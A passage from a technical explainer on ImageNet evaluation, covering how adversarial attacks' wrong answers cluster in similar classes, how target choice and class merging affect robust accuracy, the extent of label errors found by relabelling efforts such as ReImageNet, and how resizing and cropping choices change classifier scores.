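In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong answer was among the fooled network's five highest-ranked classes for the original photograph. (The text also gives a count of 215,717, which would be 74.6%.) One of those five is the correct class, leaving only four of the 999 wrong classes. If wrong answers were spread evenly over all 999, the share would be 0.4%.

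Ozbulak and colleagues also used WordNet's hierarchy to measure how often the wrong answer stayed within a group of related classes. The last column shows how often this would happen if wrong answers were spread evenly.

| Group | Classes | Wrong answers in the same group | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
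| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% |
| Vegetables | 13 | 28.2% | 1.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The canines are the 118 dog breeds and their 12 wild relatives, which in WordNet include the hyena. Canine pictures also fooled networks more often, producing an average of 21.3 successful adversarial images each, compared with 15.2 for all pictures and 11.6 for birds. Because canines have so many similar classes, a small change has more ways to succeed.

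The experiment's design may make these shares differ from those in a standard test. The L∞ budget was more than nine times the usual one. The attacks also stopped once an image became adversarial, which favours the first wrong class reached, whereas an attack that keeps raising the loss might move the image further from its original class. None of these figures comes from attacking a network directly or from a network trained to resist attacks.

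Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many of these results are plausible misclassifications rather than real successes for the attacker. They ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another should carry the same weight as misreading a road sign. But every network had classified every original photograph correctly, so the alteration did cause the error. A network that changes its answer from "whippet" to "Italian greyhound" has failed to keep a correct answer, but it is hard to say what the failure is when the answer changes from "laptop" to "notebook".

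### How the choice of target changes the result

Targeted attacks avoid some of these trivial successes, but how often they succeed depends on how the researcher picks the target. Researchers commonly use one of three rules:

- **Random:** any of the 999 wrong classes with equal probability. For a dog picture, the target is another breed 11.7% of the time. For a laptop, it is "notebook" only 0.1% of the time.
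- **Least likely:** the class with the lowest score for the original photograph. This rules out swaps between similar breeds and is usually among the hardest targets.
- **Second most likely:** the class that ranks just below the correct one. This is usually an easy target, and the result will be close to that of an untargeted attack.

In the laptop example, an attack might need a budget of 1.3/255 to reach the second most likely class and more than 10.2/255 to reach the least likely one. Two studies could therefore attack the same network with the same budget of 4/255 and report opposite results if they targeted different classes.

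Carlini and Wagner reported targeted attack results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. On the same photographs and with the same budget, the best possible untargeted attack succeeds at least as often as the best targeted one, because any change that makes the model predict the target class also makes it misclassify the image. Ozbulak and colleagues note that on ImageNet, targeted attacks transfer between models far less often than untargeted ones, and that many studies therefore report only untargeted transfer, without examining which wrong classes the models predict.

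The least likely and second most likely classes also depend on the network, so choosing targets from each network's own scores can give two networks different targets for the same photograph. A study can avoid this by using a fixed list of random targets, provided that it publishes the list and excludes each photograph's correct class.

### Restricted ImageNet and other coarser versions

Another way to avoid trivial successes is to merge the classes. Restricted ImageNet, a common choice in research on robust training, keeps 203 of the thousand classes and merges them into nine groups: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. It defines each group by position in the sorted list, with dogs at 151 to 268. In the 1,001-class numbering, the same range includes the sea lion and omits the Mexican hairless.

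When the classes in a group count as one, changing the network's prediction from whippet to beagle no longer counts as a successful attack. The attacker has to change it to a cat, a fish or something else outside the group. For the same network, photographs and perturbation budget, merging classes can raise the true robust accuracy but not lower it, because any perturbation that moves the prediction out of the group also moves it out of the original class.

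In Ozbulak and colleagues' results, 45,089 of 53,294 successful attacks on canine pictures ended at another canine class. If all canines were one class, only the remaining 8,205 (15.4%) would still count as successes. But this would make the networks look too robust, because the attacks were not required to reach a class outside the group before stopping. A fair test has to rerun the attack with a loss that treats the whole group as correct.

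There are other reasons why robust accuracy on Restricted ImageNet can't be compared with a 1,000-class figure. The dataset leaves out all the artefacts, and researchers usually train a new network for the nine groups instead of merging the outputs of an existing one. The baseline is also much higher. If the test uses all 50 validation photographs of each class, a program that always answers "dog" scores 118/203, or 58.1%, and no attack can lower that score. On the full benchmark, always naming one breed scores 0.1%.

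Smaller selections of classes have a similar problem even when they merge none. Imagenette, for instance, consists of ten classes that are easy to tell apart, including the tench, the church and the parachute. An attacker has nine wrong classes to aim for, and none is a near-synonym of the correct one.

### Do robust networks divide the world as people do?

Overlapping classes explain some of the mistakes that attacks produce, but networks trained to resist attacks also disagree with people about classes that nobody would normally confuse. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four animal classes (lion, golden retriever, indigo bunting and tailed frog) and four vehicle classes (race car, military plane, garbage truck and container ship).

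Their pictures were not altered photographs. They came from BigGAN, a network that generates images from a list of random numbers and a mixture of classes. For each pair of robust classifiers, a search program adjusted these inputs until one classifier gave a high probability to class $A$ and the other to class $B$. It did so by minimising

$$-\log p_1(A \mid x) - \log p_2(B \mid x),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two classifiers' probabilities for the picture $x$. Four classifiers make six pairs, and eight classes make 56 ordered pairs. With three pictures for each combination, there were 1,008 in all. Sixty people took part online, and ten of them judged each picture by choosing between the two classes.

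On the pictures made with a given classifier, that classifier agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance level. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers agreed with them only about 50% of the time.

The four classifiers had to agree with the human choices about 50% of the time on average. The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, so each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. One classifier could still have agreed with people far more often than the others. In simulations where the human answers came from one classifier's probabilities, that classifier agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, but no classifier stood out in the real experiment.

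Seventeen other robust networks from RobustBench, Croce and colleagues' public leaderboard, provide a fairer comparison because the search did not use them. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

These pictures differ from any photograph by far more than the perturbation limit of 4/255, so the disagreement doesn't contradict the networks' measured robustness. Training against small changes directly constrains a network's answers only near real photographs. Among the 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy under attack and agreement with people.

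## How many labels are wrong, and how does that change the scores?

Even when two classes are clearly distinct, a photograph's label can be wrong or name only one of several things in the picture. In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, a complete relabelling of the validation set. By their count, about 12% of the original labels are wrong. Researchers still measure nearly every ImageNet-1K score, with or without an attack, against the original labels.

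### How the annotators relabelled the photographs

Volkov and colleagues recruited and trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50. They included geology specialists, dog enthusiasts and car enthusiasts, but no professional experts on the classes. Each annotator worked on one group of related classes at a time, such as terriers, so nobody had to keep all 1,000 in mind.

For each photograph, the annotation software showed up to five boxes proposed by an object detector and the 20 classes that OpenCLIP ranked highest, with example pictures. Annotators could also look up animals on iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified wildlife photographs. They drew a box around each object and gave it one or more classes. For example, a wool cardigan counts as both "cardigan" and "wool".

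At first the annotators had to label every visible object. Some objects were a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from context, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The new rule was to label what a person notices immediately. When the paper came out, the annotators were still checking their work a second time, this time with suggestions from language models that can read images. Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes from this second check.

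| What the annotators found | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid class, the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several valid classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid class, but not the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid classes, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No valid class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to 6,036 wrong labels, or 12.1%. Altogether, 33.3% of the photographs have several valid classes. Some errors are obvious, such as a picture labelled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. A less obvious one is a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" that is a sidewinder, an American species that looks nearly the same. The annotators confirmed this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

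### Scoring a photograph with several valid classes

Let $L_i$ be the set of valid classes for photograph $i$, and let $L_i^*$ be the same set with synonymous classes added, so that "notebook" counts wherever "laptop" does. If $p_i$ is the model's answer, $I$ the set of photographs and $N$ those with no valid class, the new accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{number of photographs in } I \text{ but not in } N \text{ with } p_i \in L_i^*}{\text{number of photographs in } I \text{ but not in } N}.$$

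Each photograph that counts therefore scores 1 if the model names any of its valid classes and 0 if it does not.

One photograph with the original label "computer mouse" has eight valid classes: computer mouse, space bar, desk, sweatshirt, computer keyboard, cellular telephone, T-shirt and window shade. A model that answers "desk" scores 0 with the original label and 1 with the new labels. A model that answers "ostrich" scores 0 with either. For the picture of the suspension bridge, the answer "pier" scores 1 with the original label and 0 with the new labels.

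This rule is more lenient than the old one, so the new percentages aren't directly comparable with older published scores. Still, photographs with more valid classes tend to be cluttered scenes and aren't much easier to classify. EVA-02, a vision transformer and the most accurate model in the comparison, scored 90.7% on photographs with two valid classes and 92.3% on those with six or more.

The table gives results for five of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested. EVA-02 and EfficientNetV2 were trained on ImageNet's labels, and SigLIP 2 was trained on images paired with text. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are language models that accept images. They describe the picture in free text, and software then picks the closest class name. The last column covers the 2,763 photographs with a single valid class that differs from the original label.

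| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change | New labels, disputed photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 35.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 | 36.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 | 45.7% |

These figures leave out the 1,886 photographs with no valid class. On all 50,000, EVA-02 scores 90.73% with the original labels and GPT-5.4 scores 71.32%.

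*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by much of the same team, counted any answer on such photographs as correct. Under that rule, the gains calculated from ReImageNet's totals would be 1.0 point instead of 0.05 for EVA-02, and 7.2 points instead of 5.1 for GPT-5.4. Corrected scores therefore need to be reported with their scoring rule.

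### Why models trained on the original labels gain least

The organisers labelled the training photographs by the same process as the validation photographs, so a network trained on them can learn the biases of that process along with the objects. *Are we done with ImageNet?* gives the example of photographs labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, each with its own class. A model that named one of the valid classes at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best networks in 2020, matched it 71% of the time. It had apparently learned which of the valid classes was likely to be the label.

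EVA-02's score rose only slightly under ReImageNet's labels because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. ReImageNet's annotators rejected the original label but found a valid class in 4,150 photographs. EVA-02 predicted a valid class on about 1,396 of these, all of which had counted as wrong before. Its total rose by only about 24 correct answers, so at least 1,370 answers that had counted as correct must now count as wrong. These must all be on the same 4,150 photographs, because an answer that matched the original label still counts as correct wherever that label is valid. EVA-02 had therefore predicted the rejected label on at least about a third of the 4,150.

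The photographs with no valid class show the same pattern. Judging by the difference between the scores with and without them, EVA-02 gave the original label on about 75% of these photographs and GPT-5.4 on about 40%. Learned bias explains only part of this agreement, because the original label is often the closest class available and EVA-02 matches the original labels more often in general.

Kisel and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 625 relabelled classes. EVA-02 lost 0.1 points, while PaliGemma 2, a language model that accepts images, gained 10.8. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found a similar effect among ordinary networks in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. On photographs whose labels they corrected, larger networks matched the wrong original label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. These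 photographs were too few to change the ranking on the whole validation set.

All ten models scored between 29% and 46% on the photographs where ReImageNet replaced the original label, both on those with one valid class and on those with several. Wrong labels are evidently concentrated on pictures that are hard to classify. The scores are also low because models repeat labels they learned in training and because some of the new labels are probably wrong.

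The ranking of the models is more informative, because it depends on whether the old and new labels agree. Where they agree on a single class, EVA-02 beats GPT-5.4 by 96.9% to 80.9%. Where they disagree, GPT-5.4 leads by 46.1% to 35.6%. This reversal would be expected if part of EVA-02's usual lead came from learning how the organisers labelled images. However, the comparison may favour the language models, because the annotators saw suggestions from similar models. Volkov and colleagues concede that these suggestions may have influenced some decisions.

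### Earlier relabelling efforts

ReImageNet was at least the sixth attempt to check the validation labels. The first three date from 2020: *Are we done with ImageNet?*, whose labels are known as ReaL; *From ImageNet to Image Classification*; and a study by Vaishaal Shankar and others that used expert reviewers. The last column shows the share that Volkov and colleagues give for each set of labels.

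| Work | Photographs checked | Who checked them | Several valid classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) | 24,889 | five crowd workers for each set of up to eight classes | 14.9% of all 50,000 |
| Shankar and others (2020) | 20,000 | three experts, reviewing the answers of 70 models | 18.3% |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) | 10,000 | several crowd workers per photograph | 21.6% |
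| Northcutt and colleagues (2021) | 5,440 | five crowd workers, comparing two classes | 11.0% of those checked |
| *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) | 676 | five expert reviewers | not measured |
| Volkov and colleagues (2026) | 50,000 | seven trained annotators | 33.3% |

The rates differ partly because the studies divide by different totals. For ReaL, the researchers kept the original label without review whenever six models all agreed with it, so half the photographs have one label by default. Of the photographs that people reviewed, about 29% had several valid classes or a class with a synonym.

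Northcutt and colleagues used a network's predicted probabilities to flag 5,440 suspicious labels. Workers then said whether they saw the original class, the class the network predicted, both or neither. They saw both in 597 photographs, which is 11.0% of those flagged and 1.2% of the validation set. They rejected 2,916 of the labels, or 5.8% of the set. The 5.8% is a lower bound because nobody checked the unflagged photographs.

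The rates also depend on which objects count. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to their original plan of labelling everything visible. Most earlier efforts asked people only about classes that a model had proposed, and such lists go out of date as newer models give different answers. *When does dough become a bagel?* re-examined the 676 apparent mistakes of one large vision transformer on Shankar's labels. In 221 cases, the model gave an answer that none of the earlier models had given, and the reviewers decided that the model was right or the label was wrong in 140 of these. In all, they found that 298 of the 676 were not clear mistakes, which raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

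Even the two relabellings that cover the whole validation set often disagree. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares them on the 48,912 photographs for which ReImageNet's annotators reached a decision. The original label is wrong according to both in 3,008 cases (6.1%), according to ReImageNet alone in 2,402, and according to ReaL alone in 4,448. The error rate is therefore about half the 12% figure if both relabellings must agree that a label is wrong, and about 20% if one is enough.

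### How many photographs show none of the classes?

ReImageNet's 3.8% corresponds to 1,886 photographs with no valid class. A related paper, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), starts from a larger number, reporting that ReImageNet's annotators left 2,597 photographs without a class. The annotators had marked 2,123 of these as "uncertain" and only 474 as showing no ImageNet-1K class.

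Neither paper explains the gap between 1,886 and 2,597. The annotators were still revisiting uncertain cases, so the two counts may come from different stages of the work.

Rozumnyi and colleagues had two people independently examine each of the 2,597 photographs, using a description by GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and examples of similar classes. A third person joined them when they disagreed. They found that 655 photographs show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". Another 962 contain a valid class, and the reviewers couldn't settle the remaining 980. Of the 474 photographs that the earlier annotators had confidently placed outside the 1,000 classes, 197 contain a valid class.

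Based on this review, between 655 and 1,635 of the 2,597 photographs have no valid class, which is 1.3% to 3.3% of the validation set. The 3.8% figure is therefore probably too high. The 12% figure may also be slightly too high, depending on how many of the 962 photographs were originally labeled correctly.

### "Hard" test sets collect wrong labels

Once most models do well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the pictures that models still get wrong. But a model can also be marked wrong when its answer is right, because the label is wrong. To measure this effect, Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels on the validation set. All 66 were marked wrong on 1,892 photographs. Of those with a clear decision in ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

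If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of photographs that a selection keeps, and $c$ the share of the wrongly labelled photographs that it keeps, then the share of wrong labels in the selection is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

Here $\pi$ is 11.1% and $f$ is about 3.7%. The selection keeps about 21% of the wrongly labelled photographs ($c$) but only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones, so $\theta$ is about 61%. Each time a stricter selection halves the number of photographs, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4. Only 11% of the photographs that all 66 classifiers missed were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind someone building a hard test would want.

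Published test sets have the same problem to varying degrees. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, could not classify at any of 324 zoom settings. About half of them come from the validation set, and for 32% of these, every answer the benchmark accepts is wrong by ReImageNet's labels. ImageNet-A has a lower error rate. It consists of web photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies, and people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the models had failed. One person who labelled a sample without seeing any model's answers found 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet-1K.

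Volkov and colleagues estimated label errors in derived test sets by checking the labels against answers on which two models agreed. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer for 6,801 photographs in ImageNetV2, and that answer differed from the label 11.15% of the time. On the original validation set, their shared answers were wrong 4.74% of the time, judged by the new labels. If bad labels explain the difference, at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 pictures are mislabeled. The same method gives 5.8% for ImageNet-A and 5.6% for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. These figures are lower bounds only if the two models are as reliable on the derived set as on the original validation set, which is doubtful for ImageNet-A because its pictures were chosen for being hard.

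Guo used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge the labels of pictures that nobody had relabelled, and counted a label as wrong if both models rejected it. On validation photographs that classifiers had failed on, 86% of the labels that both models rejected were wrong according to ReImageNet, and the models found 68% of the wrong labels. On randomly chosen photographs, these figures fell to 68% and 47%. On ImageNet-A, the models found only one of the 14 errors that the human annotator found. The human check is also limited, because it relied on a single volunteer, who marked 28% of the pictures as unclear. The 61% and 32% figures come from ReImageNet's labels, so they don't depend on the models' judgments.

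Correcting the labels raises scores more when the original labels still count as correct. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best of Guo's 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when the new classes were added to the accepted answers. When only classes present in the picture counted, it rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it lost credit for naming objects that were not there.

### What label errors do to robust accuracy

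A wrong or incomplete label, such as "pier" for the suspension bridge or "computer mouse" for the desk, can make an attack test's result misleading in several ways.

| Original label | Answer before the attack | Answer after the attack | Standard result | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pier | suspension bridge | suspension bridge | wrong before the attack | right throughout |
| pier | pier | pier | robust | wrong throughout |
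| pier | pier | suspension bridge | attack succeeded | the attack corrected the answer |
| computer mouse | computer mouse | desk | attack succeeded | right throughout |
| computer mouse | desk | desk | wrong before the attack | right throughout |

If an image's original label is valid but incomplete, accepting the other valid classes as well can raise a model's robust accuracy but can't lower it. Correcting a wrong label can raise or lower the score.

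Attacking only the photographs that a model classified correctly removes some of the wrong labels but keeps those that the model also predicts. For EVA-02, the figures above imply that at least 6% of the answers counted as correct on the full validation set are classes that ReImageNet's annotators rejected. Guo's figures suggest a similar share for ResNet-50. Its answer differs from the label on about a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those have wrong labels, which leaves wrong labels on about 5% of the photographs where its answer is counted as correct.

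A rough calculation shows how large the effects could be. Reznik and colleagues list a robust Swin-L network that scored 79.7% on 1,000 validation photographs and 62.3% under AutoAttack with the usual budget of 4/255. That is 797 correct answers before the attack and 623 after it, so the attack broke 174. Nobody has published how these divide between good and bad labels, so the following shares are assumptions:

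- If 6% of the 797 correct answers match a wrong label, and they survive the attack as often as the rest, about 37 of the 623 robust answers are really wrong.
- If 31% of the 174 broken photographs have a second valid class, as in the whole validation set, and the attack moved half of these to such a class, the model was still right on about 27.
- If the network named a valid class on another 28 photographs with a wrong label, which is EVA-02's rate, and 78% of those answers survive, that adds about 22.

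The corrected total would be $623 - 37 + 27 + 22 = 635$, or 63.5%. The errors largely cancel for this network but may not for others. ConvNeXt-L, another robust network, is only 2.2 points behind Swin-L in the same test, so a modest difference in how the two handle badly labelled photographs could change their order.

Rescoring old attack results with the new labels would still overestimate robustness, just as merging classes after an attack does, because an attack that had reached "desk" had no reason to go further. A proper test would rerun the attack and try to make this margin negative:

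$$\max_{c \in L^*} f(x+\delta)_c \; - \max_{c \notin L^*} f(x+\delta)_c .$$

It would also need complete lists of valid classes, because a list built from models' predictions on unaltered photographs may omit a valid class that a model predicts only under attack.

No published study appears to have recomputed robust accuracy on ImageNet-1K with corrected labels. Ozbulak and colleagues come closest with their study of which wrong classes models predict under attack. They didn't check whether those classes matched other objects in the picture, as some probably did. Guo found that corrected labels raised the "effective robustness" of 22 image-text models on ImageNet-Hard from −3.7 to +2.1 points. This measures how well models handle unusual pictures, given their accuracy on ordinary ones, and involves no attacker.

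## How does a photograph become a 224 by 224 input?

ImageNet's photographs vary in size and shape, so software has to shrink and crop each one before a classifier can process it. These steps determine which objects stay in the picture, how large they appear and what pixel values an attack starts from.

### The usual test procedure

The usual procedure shrinks a photograph until its shorter side has 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 by 224 square and divides every value by 255. For a photograph 500 pixels wide and 375 high, the scale factor is 256/375, or about 0.683, so the width becomes 341. The crop then removes 16 rows of pixels at the top, 16 at the bottom, and 117 columns from the two sides together. It keeps this share of the picture:

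$$\frac{224 \times 224}{341 \times 256} = \frac{50{,}176}{87{,}296} \approx 57.5\%.$$

The crop covers a square of about 328 by 328 pixels in the original photograph, so it removes anything within 86 pixels of the left or right edge. If a photograph's longer side is $r$ times its shorter side, the crop keeps about $0.766/r$ of the area. That is 77% of a square photograph, 51% of one in the common 3:2 format, and 38% of a panorama twice as wide as it is high.

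Descriptions of this procedure are often ambiguous. The Robustness library's documentation page, *robustness.data_augmentation module*, describes test images as "Resized to 256x256 then center cropped to 224x224", and *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of robust networks, uses similar wording. Read literally, these descriptions mean that the photograph is squashed into a square. This would scale the example's width by 0.512 and its height by 0.683, so a round plate would become an oval three-quarters as wide as it is high.

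The wording doesn't prove that anyone squashes the pictures, though. Croce and colleagues also write "256x256" in a news item about RobustBench, but their code example for new submissions uses `Resize(256)`. In torchvision, PyTorch's image library, a single number sets the length of the shorter side and keeps the proportions. Squashing would take a pair of numbers, `Resize((256, 256))`. Anyone who wants to repeat a published result should check the `Resize` call in its code.

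The table compares four procedures on the same 500 by 375 photograph.

| Procedure | Size after resizing | Share of the photograph kept | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter side to 256, then centre crop | 341 × 256 | 57.5% | unchanged |
| Squash to 256 × 256, then centre crop | 256 × 256 | 76.6% | 25% narrower |
| Shorter side to 224, then centre crop | 299 × 224 | 74.9% | unchanged |
| Squash to 224 × 224, no crop | 224 × 224 | 100% | 25% narrower |

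Some software crops before it resizes. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) gives the example of cutting out the central 87.5% of a picture and then resizing it. If the software takes 87.5% of both the width and the height and forces the result into a square, the network receives almost the same picture as in the second row of the table. According to the same paper, people who evaluate someone else's model often overlook the cropping method and so get a different accuracy.

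### Where 256 and 224 come from

The 256-pixel resize and 224-pixel crop both go back to AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its shorter side and kept the central 256 by 256 square. During training, they cut a 224 by 224 square from a random position inside it and sometimes mirrored it, which gave the network more varied pictures to learn from. They kept the extra 32 pixels in each dimension so that the crop's position could vary, which allowed 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions.

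At test time, they cut five squares from the image, one from each corner and one from the middle, added the mirror image of each, and averaged the network's probabilities over all ten. Later work mostly uses the central square alone, which takes a tenth of the computation. The difference in accuracy can be small. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron et al., 2019) reports 83.7% with one crop and 83.9% with ten for PNASNet-5, a large network.

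Cropping the middle makes sense because photographers tend to put their subject there. The number 224 also happens to suit later networks. ResNet-50 reduces the width and height by a factor of 32 over several stages, so a 224-pixel input becomes a 7 by 7 grid. When Touvron and colleagues enlarged the test crop one pixel at a time, ResNet-50's accuracy fluctuated, dropping at multiples of 32, where the final grid changes size. They therefore used only multiples of 32 in their other experiments.

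### Objects look larger in training than in the test

Most training code now uses random resized crops instead of AlexNet's fixed-size crops. The code picks a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the photograph, varies its proportions a little, and stretches it to 224 by 224. These limits are common but not universal, according to *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020). The code enlarges smaller rectangles more, which makes the objects in them look bigger.

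The test procedure has no such enlargement. Touvron and colleagues calculated the mismatch for a square photograph. If the side of the random crop is $\sigma$ times the side of the photograph, then

$$\frac{\text{size of an object in the test}}{\text{size of the same object in training}} = \sigma \times \frac{256}{224}.$$

A dog that is 200 pixels high in a 400 by 400 photograph is 128 pixels high in the test. In training it is 112 pixels high if the crop covers the whole photograph ($\sigma = 1$), but 224 if the crop covers a quarter of the area ($\sigma = 0.5$). The smallest $\sigma$ is about 0.28, the square root of 0.08, and at that value the dog in the test is a third of its size in training. Averaged over all random crops, objects in the test are about 0.80 times as large as in training.

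Convolutional networks must learn to recognise an object at each size, so larger test pictures should help. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels, enlarging the resized picture and the crop together so that the crop still covered the same part of the photograph.

| Side of the test crop | 128 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

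Testing at 288 pixels instead of 224 raised accuracy by 1.4 points without changing any weights. Beyond 288, a second effect dominates. Before its last layer, ResNet-50 averages over the final grid, which grows from 7 by 7 at 224 pixels to 14 by 14 at 448, so the averages have a different spread from those the last layer was trained on. Retraining only the last layers for larger pictures mostly fixed this and raised accuracy to 79.0% at 384 pixels. Smaller training pictures helped in the same way as larger test pictures. A ResNet-50 trained at 160 pixels and tested at 224 scored 77.3%, slightly more than one trained and tested at 224.

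To check whether random resized crops caused the mismatch, Touvron and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with random crops of a fixed size. Its accuracy rose only from 74.6% at 224 pixels to 75.2% at 256, and fell to 71.7% at 384. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from the random enlargement. Random enlargement is still worth using, because the network trained with it was 2.4 points more accurate at 224 pixels.

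### Settings that change from model to model

Many current models come with their own test settings. In timm, a widely used collection of image models, users can set the input resolution, the interpolation method and the crop fraction, which Hugging Face's *Data* defines as the output size divided by the resize size. For a 224-pixel input, a crop fraction of 0.875 gives the usual resize size of 256. A crop fraction of 1 removes nothing from the shorter side, as in the third row of the earlier table. Users can also set the crop mode to "center", "border" or "squash", and can imitate early TensorFlow preprocessing for models that come from TensorFlow. The function `resolve_data_config` looks up the right settings for a given model.

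Input resolution varies widely between models. EVA-02, the most accurate model in ReImageNet's comparison, takes 448 by 448 pixel images, with four times as many values as the usual 224 by 224 input.

Researchers disagree about whether to use each model's own preprocessing settings when comparing models. A network usually scores best with the preprocessing its makers intended, so a shared procedure puts some networks at a disadvantage. But the makers may have tuned their settings on the validation set, and a shared procedure removes that freedom. A shared procedure seems better for comparing training methods, while each model's own settings better indicate how well the model will work for someone who downloads it.

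### Why two "bilinear" resizers give different pictures

Shrinking a picture means computing a value for each pixel of a smaller grid, and the new pixels mostly fall between the old ones. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest old pixel. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average, in which an old pixel at distance $d$ has the weight

$$K(d) = \max(0,\, 1 - |d|).$$

Bicubic interpolation uses a curved function instead of a straight line and reaches two pixels in each direction.

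Bilinear interpolation gives zero weight to pixels more than one pixel away from the sampling point, so when the software shrinks a picture strongly, it ignores some of the original pixels. For example, suppose a row of pixels has the values 255, 0, 0, 0 repeated many times, which makes thin white lines on black. If the software shrinks the row by a factor of four, each new pixel falls midway between the second and third pixels of a group. Both are black, so the white lines disappear, an error called aliasing.

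The remedy is to smooth the picture before shrinking it. For a scale factor $s$, the software widens the filter by replacing $K(d)$ with $K(sd)$, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. In the example, $s$ is 1/4 and every new pixel becomes 64, a dark grey that matches the average of the lines. For the 500 by 375 photograph, $s$ is 0.683 and the filter reaches 1.46 pixels instead of 1, so smoothing has a much milder effect but still changes most pixels near an edge.

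*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) found that Pillow, Python's usual image library, widens the filter in this way, but that OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not by default. TensorFlow 2 offered it as an option.

*A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) shows that, even with resizers that smooth, shrinking a picture by half twice generally gives a different result from shrinking it to a quarter in one step. Running the usual procedure on a smaller copy of ImageNet, stored to save disk space, will therefore produce slightly different inputs from running it on the original files.

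### How much accuracy depends on the resizer

The most detailed measurements come from *SysNoise* (2023), in which researchers at the company SenseTime and two universities trained ResNet-50 networks with one resizer and tested them with others. Pillow's bilinear method is a natural starting point because PyTorch's official ImageNet example uses it, as *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) points out.

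| Resizer in the test | Trained with Pillow bilinear | Trained with OpenCV bilinear | Trained with a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57% | 75.84% | 76.15% |
| Pillow bicubic | 76.51% | 76.45% | 76.34% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.35% | 76.68% | 76.44% |
| OpenCV bicubic | 74.07% | 76.44% | 76.33% |
| Pillow nearest-neighbour | 72.17% | 75.27% | 75.88% |

For the network trained with Pillow bilinear, switching to Pillow bicubic reduced the number of correct answers by 30 out of 50,000, while switching to OpenCV bilinear reduced it by 613. The library can therefore matter more than the interpolation formula, and a paper that reports only "bilinear" doesn't identify the library.

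Accuracy falls when the training and test resizers differ. OpenCV's pictures are not simply worse, since the network trained on them scored 76.68% on them. The loss also depends on the direction of the mismatch. Networks trained on Pillow's smoothed pictures lost up to 4.5 points on sharper, aliased ones, while the network trained with OpenCV bilinear never lost more than 1.5. Choosing a resizer at random for each training step made the network much less sensitive to the resizer, but lowered its accuracy on Pillow bilinear by 0.4 points.

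The size of the effect also depends on the network. In a broader test, SysNoise trained 26 networks on pictures prepared with NVIDIA's DALI software and tested them with 11 other resizers. ResNet-50 lost 0.75 points on average and 1.69 with the worst resizer. Swin-Base, a larger vision transformer, lost 0.21 on average and 1.27 at worst. A tiny network designed for microcontrollers lost 4.02 on average and 9.31 at worst.

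### JPEG decoders and software versions

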